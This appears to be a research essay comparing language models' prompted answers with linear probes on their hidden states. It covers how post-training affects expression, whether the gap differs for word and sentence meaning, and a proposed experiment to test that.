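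Probes on the text states changed very little. However, training on the conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline that the official SFT caused, perhaps because it used only 2% of the conversations and adjusted far fewer weights. The study shows that a small amount of training can determine how a model answers, but not which data caused the original decline.

### Expression, knowledge and the late layers

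In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge in pre-training and that post-training mainly teaches them how to present it. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis more precise by asking how long a program must be to get a given performance out of a model. In the checkpoints they analysed, pre-trained models could already perform strongly, but often only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs of less than a kilobyte were enough.

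This supports the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to use, as do studies of single components. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that the attention heads that make models follow hints in multiple-choice questions already exist after pre-training, and later training changes when and how strongly models use them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that post-training hardly affected the components that retrieve an answer, but more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest early heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt, from 0.051 to 0.116.

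Better expression could simply come from a change in the last few layers, and there is some evidence for this. *The Convergence Gap* (Yifan Zhou, 2026) compared the next-token predictions at every layer of six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned models reached their final prediction later. Zhou then swapped feed-forward networks between the two versions. Putting late ones from the instruction-tuned model into the base model increased the distance between the layers' predictions and the final one by 0.34 nats, while early and middle ones slightly reduced it. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

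Zhou also replaced the late networks of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B with those of the base model. A judge preferred the unaltered model's replies on 94.7% of prompts that called for an assistant's style, but accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell only from 51.7% to 48.3%. The late layers therefore seem to matter a lot for the style of an answer. However, Zhou measured the delay in the last fifth of the layers, where changes to late layers are most likely to show up, and cautions that the late layers may depend on changes in earlier ones. In the stitching experiments on authorship and negation, weights in the early and middle layers were important. Gupta and colleagues likewise transferred most of the effect of a suggested answer between two stages of post-training by swapping attention in six middle layers.

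Fine-tuning can also change how a model processes the prompt or how it writes the answer. A model stores vectors for earlier tokens and uses them, through attention, to process later ones. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, then had the original models write answers using the fine-tuned models' stored vectors. Habits such as always replying in German mostly carried over, as did part of the harmful behaviour caused by training on bad medical advice. With all the vectors exchanged, 4.8% of the original Qwen2.5's answers showed this harmful behaviour, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and none for the original model with its own vectors. For these behaviours, much of the change was in how the model processed the prompt.

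Skills such as extracting data in a fixed format generally didn't carry over, and seemed to need the fine-tuned weights while the model was writing. It is therefore harder to say that this part of fine-tuning brings out something the original model could already do. With stronger training, the habits also depended less on the stored vectors.

Post-training seems to change expression more than knowledge in these studies, if knowledge means what probes can find in the tokens of a text. But expression then includes which information the model selects, how it combines a fact with a negation, and what it treats as evidence that an AI wrote something. A better score after training on a task, such as Flan-T5's on word senses, doesn't show which of these changed. A query–probe gap measured in a base model also doesn't carry over to the assistant built from it. In Apertus, post-training closed the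 gap completely for negated statements and widened it for chat messages.

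## Whether the gap is larger for words than for sentences

The size of the gap might also depend on whether a question is about words or sentences. Zhao and colleagues regard question answering as mainly a test of sentence meaning, and they write that Liu and colleagues had earlier found "no significant difference between queries and probes" on it. Zhao and colleagues found a large gap in their own word tasks, so they suggest that queries may be especially poor at capturing word meaning.

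The earlier results don't fit that description. Liu and colleagues call the probe's lead on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, "substantial". The description fits BoolQ better, and perhaps SciQ, because on both sets the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

### The gaps side by side

The table gives the lowest and highest figures across models, two for each sentence task and five for each word task.

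| Task | Unit | Guessing (%) | Query accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Sentence | 50 | 61.8 | 0.7–1.1 |
| SciQ | Sentence | 50 | 76.1–84.1 | 2.7–4.5 |
| CREAK | Sentence | 50 | 50.4–51.1 | 12.4–20.6 |
| Word-in-Context | Word | 50 | 49–53 | 9–15 |
| Analogies | Word | 25 | 25–35 | 8–26 |

The average gap is larger for word tasks than for sentence tasks, 14.8 points against 7.0, but this difference depends on the choice of datasets, and the ranges overlap. The sentence task CREAK averages 16.5 points, more than the 12.6 for the word task Word-in-Context.

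GPT-2 is the only model family in both studies, although one used the XL version and the other doesn't specify a size. Its gaps were 9 and 8 points on the two word-level tasks, and 1.1, 2.7 and 12.4 points on the three sentence-level tasks.

The table leaves out the third word task, recognising names. Its gaps in F1 ranged from 40 to 92 points, but much of that is because the query had no option for ordinary words.

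### Where the gaps are large

The largest gaps in the table, including those on CREAK and Word-in-Context, come from queries that did no better than guessing. The same pattern holds within the analogy task, where BERT's queries scored 25% and 26% and had gaps of 26 and 22 points, while GPT-2's and T5's queries scored 31% to 35% and had gaps of 8 to 16 points.

When a query performs at chance, the gap equals the probe's lead over guessing. Queries were near chance on both Word-in-Context and CREAK, so comparing the gaps on the two datasets in effect compares the probes' accuracies, which were 58% to 65% on Word-in-Context and 63.5% and 71.0% on CREAK. This comparison can't show whether word meaning is harder to express than sentence meaning.

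The small gap on BoolQ is hard to interpret for a different reason. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J both scored exactly 61.8% when prompted, probably because both gave the same answer to nearly every question. If so, the probes, at 62.9% and 62.5%, were barely better than a constant answer. The gap would then be small because both methods did poorly, and it wouldn't be evidence that the models' answers match their internal representations.

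SciQ is the only sentence task where the queries clearly worked, and its format may have helped. On BoolQ and CREAK, the researchers compared the probabilities of "true" and "false". On SciQ, they compared those of two written answers to the same question, so a general preference for "true" or "false" couldn't affect the result. GPT-J's query probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on SciQ but poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK.

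### Large gaps on whole sentences

Other studies have found larger gaps on sentences than any in the table. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, where each label applies to a whole argument, the probe beat Qwen3-0.6B's answers by about 40 points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference was only 1.8 points. Both gaps were measured on the same arguments, so the unit of meaning can't explain why one was more than twenty times the other.

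*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap of similar size, from tests on base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The tests used minimal pairs for grammar, such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter", and other pairs for knowledge of concepts, such as "Helmet can absorb shocks" and "Cap can absorb shocks". On syntax, the probes scored 97% on average and the prompted answers 56.1%.

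These two numbers aren't on the same scale. The prompted score is the accuracy of choosing between two sentences. The probe classified one sentence at a time, and its score is an F1 value that He and colleagues corrected using a probe trained on random vectors:

corrected score = F × 2(1 − R).

Here F is the real probe's F1 score and R is the random probe's. The correction lowers the score by a fifth if R is 0.6 and raises it by 2% if R is 0.49. Each sentence gets its own random vector, so a probe can't use the vectors to classify sentences it hasn't seen. R should therefore stay near 0.5 even if the real sentences contain obvious surface clues, which are the kind of shortcut the correction is meant to penalise.

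Which method looks better can depend on the metric. Wang and colleagues applied their English grammar probe to Dutch sentences with Llama 3.1 8B. String probability identified the grammatical sentence in 84% of pairs and the probe in 77%. But when they pooled all the sentences, the probe had the higher AUC, 0.65 against 0.62.

One result from He and colleagues somewhat supports the idea that word meaning is a special case. Instruction tuning clearly narrowed the gap between prompts and probes for grammar, but changed it little for concepts. The concept pairs label whole sentences, but the right answer depends on knowing, for example, what a helmet is. However, the prompts also differed. The grammar prompts had the model choose between sentences numbered 1 and 2, while the concept prompts had it continue a question such as "What can absorb shocks?" with one of two words. Grammar scores may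 have improved partly because tuning gave the model practice with numbered options.

Hu and Levy's results suggest the opposite, since prompted answers agreed best with string probabilities in word prediction and less well in the sentence tasks. This is weak evidence too, because they didn't use probes, and predicting a word isn't the same as judging its meaning. They also calculated agreement differently across tasks. For word prediction, they correlated the log probabilities that the two methods gave the correct last word, and both methods tend to give higher probabilities to words that are common or easy to guess. For the other tasks, they correlated differences between two options, which removes some of that shared variation.

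### What changes along with the unit

Even without these other studies, the original comparison couldn't isolate the effect of testing words rather than sentences, because the two sets of experiments differ in many other ways.

| | Sentence tasks | Word tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | BERT, GPT-2 and T5 |
| Prompt | One template per task | Best of ten for Word-in-Context, one selected template for analogies |
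| Answers compared | "true" and "false", or two written answers | "Yes" and "No", or four letters |
| Score from guessing | 50% | 50% or 25% |
| Probe's input | Final hidden state after a question and an answer | Average hidden states of the words, and differences between them |
| Probe's training labels | Each dataset's training questions | Word-in-Context pairs; not specified for analogies |
| Knowledge required | Facts, science and common sense | Word senses and relations between words |

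Some of these differences favour a larger gap for words. The formulas used in the word probes had the comparison built in, while the sentence probes had no built-in comparison. Choosing the best of ten prompts, however, favours a smaller gap for words.

Chance levels affect this comparison because a four-way question leaves more room for improvement than a two-way one. If we divide each gap by the distance from chance to a perfect score, the largest gap is on CREAK, a sentence task. CREAK's gaps become 25% to 41%, compared with 18% to 30% for Word-in-Context and 11% to 35% for analogies.

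The effect of model size is harder to predict. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and GPT-J has 6 billion. Hu and Frank found that the gap between prompts and string probabilities shrinks as models grow, for both word prediction and grammar. If query–probe gaps behaved the same way, the smaller models in the word study would have larger gaps on any task. But on SciQ and CREAK, the gap was larger for GPT-J than for GPT-2 XL. On CREAK, probe accuracy rose from 63.5% for GPT-2 XL to 71.0% for GPT-J, while query accuracy stayed at chance. Because size could widen or narrow the gap, we can't simply correct for it.

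### What an accuracy near 50% leaves open

Accuracies near 50% on Word-in-Context could hide a strong bias towards one answer. Half of the pairs match in meaning, so if a is the share of matching pairs that get a "Yes" and b the share of non-matching pairs that do,

accuracy = 1/2 + (a − b) / 2.

A score of 50% shows only that a and b are equal. Both could be 50%, or both could be 100%.

Suppose BERT's logit margins separated matching from non-matching pairs as well as its probe did, with a best possible accuracy of 65%. If the margins for each kind of pair were normally distributed with equal spread, their means would be about 0.77 standard deviations apart. If the cut-off between "No" and "Yes" were also two standard deviations below the midpoint between those means, the model would answer "Yes" to 99% of the matching pairs and 95% of the others, for an accuracy of 52%. The queries in the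 study scored between 49% and 53%, so the published figures are roughly consistent with this scenario.

Villuri and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-1.7B on the maze task. Its answers were correct 52.5% of the time, but its margins had an AUC of 0.80, and using a new cut-off raised accuracy to 70.9%.

Zhao and colleagues report accuracies but not how often each model answered "Yes". Picking the best of ten prompts helps somewhat, since a prompt with a better-placed cut-off would score higher, but it doesn't help if all ten have the same bias. Researchers could check for this with little work. The models are public, and because the dataset is balanced, they could place the cut-off at the median margin without using any labels. The same check would be worth running on CREAK, where the queries also scored about 50%. For BERT's analogies, the equivalent problem would be a preference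 for one letter, which would give an accuracy of about 25% if the correct options are spread evenly.

But bias is unlikely to explain every word-level gap. In the study of spoken emphasis, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that recalibrating Qwen3.8 27B's answers hardly helped, and that the probe still did better when they compared different uses of the same word. The commercial model DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the three labels in roughly the right proportions. It labelled 49.6% of words non-prominent, 21.1% prominent and 29.3% very prominent, compared with 48.0%, 27.3% and 24.7% in the recordings. Yet it found only 31.1% of the prominent words, while the best linear probe on an open model found 50.2%. It mostly put the labels on the wrong words, which a preference for one label can't explain. These results come from one task and much newer models, so they don't show whether BERT and GPT-2 were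 biased on word senses.

### An experiment that would decide it

A fair test would use the same texts for questions about words and questions about sentences. For example, one item could have four versions, combining two senses of "bank" with two answers to who followed whom.

| Text | Claim: "bank" means land beside water | Claim: Ana followed Tom |
|---|---|---|
| After a swim, Ana followed Tom to the bank. | YES | YES |
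| After a swim, Tom followed Ana to the bank. | YES | NO |
| With a cheque to cash, Ana followed Tom to the bank. | NO | YES |
| With a cheque to cash, Tom followed Ana to the bank. | NO | NO |

The clue to the meaning of "bank" comes before the word, so decoder-only models can use it. Half of the prompts would make the opposite claims, that "bank" means a place that keeps money or that Tom followed Ana, so that "swim" wouldn't always go with YES. The test would have five steps.

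1. Show each model a text and one claim, ask whether the claim is correct, and record the margin between YES and NO.
2. Train a linear probe for each kind of claim on the hidden state at the end of the same prompt. Use equally many labelled examples for both, and choose the layer with training data only.
3. Use those same labels to fit a cut-off for the margin.
4. Test everything on ambiguous words, names and verbs that were absent from training.
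5. For each kind of claim, calculate G = AUC(probe) − AUC(margin). The quantity of interest is D = G(word) − G(sentence).

If D is reliably above zero, the hidden states contain more unexpressed information about words than about sentences. Reporting accuracy before and after step 3 would show how much of any difference comes from the cut-off. These invented results show why reporting both matters.

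| Claim | Original answers (%) | Fitted cut-off (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 55 | 80 | 85 |
| Sentence | 78 | 80 | 85 |

The correction reduces the gaps from 30 points for words and 7 for sentences to 5 points for both. The original gaps look like strong support for Zhao and colleagues, but the corrected gaps would mean that the model had a bias on one kind of question and no greater difficulty expressing what it represents about words.

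The two kinds of claim may still differ in difficulty. A classifier trained only on the text could learn that "swim" goes with water, but word counts can't show who followed whom. Researchers would need to report such a classifier's score for both claims. They would also need easy and hard items of each kind to compare the gaps at similar probe accuracy. A second probe on the word "bank" itself could show whether the model had identified the word's sense but not carried it to the end of the prompt. That score should not be included in D, because no single word plays the same role in the sentence claim.

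The size of the test is manageable. If exactly one of the two methods is right on a fifth of the items, then with 2,000 independent texts the difference between the accuracy gaps for words and sentences would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points. Texts built around the same word aren't independent, so the analysis should resample whole words, much as Villuri and colleagues resampled whole proofs.

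The models should cover several sizes within each family, before and after post-training. Hu and Frank used a regression to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's size, the method and their interaction, letting these effects vary between model families. Adding the unit of meaning to that regression would show whether the advantage of probing differs between words and sentences, and whether any difference disappears in larger models.

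An experiment comparing words with sentences would need to test several properties of each, because the gap can differ widely even among properties of the same kind. Choo and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for three labels on the same requests, and the gap ranged from 1.2 to 18.5 points, although all three labels described the whole request. The word properties could include word sense, type of name and emphasis, and the sentence properties could include negation, truth and who did what. If the gap varied as much within each group as between the two, knowing whether a property belongs to a word or a sentence wouldn't help much in predicting where prompts fail.
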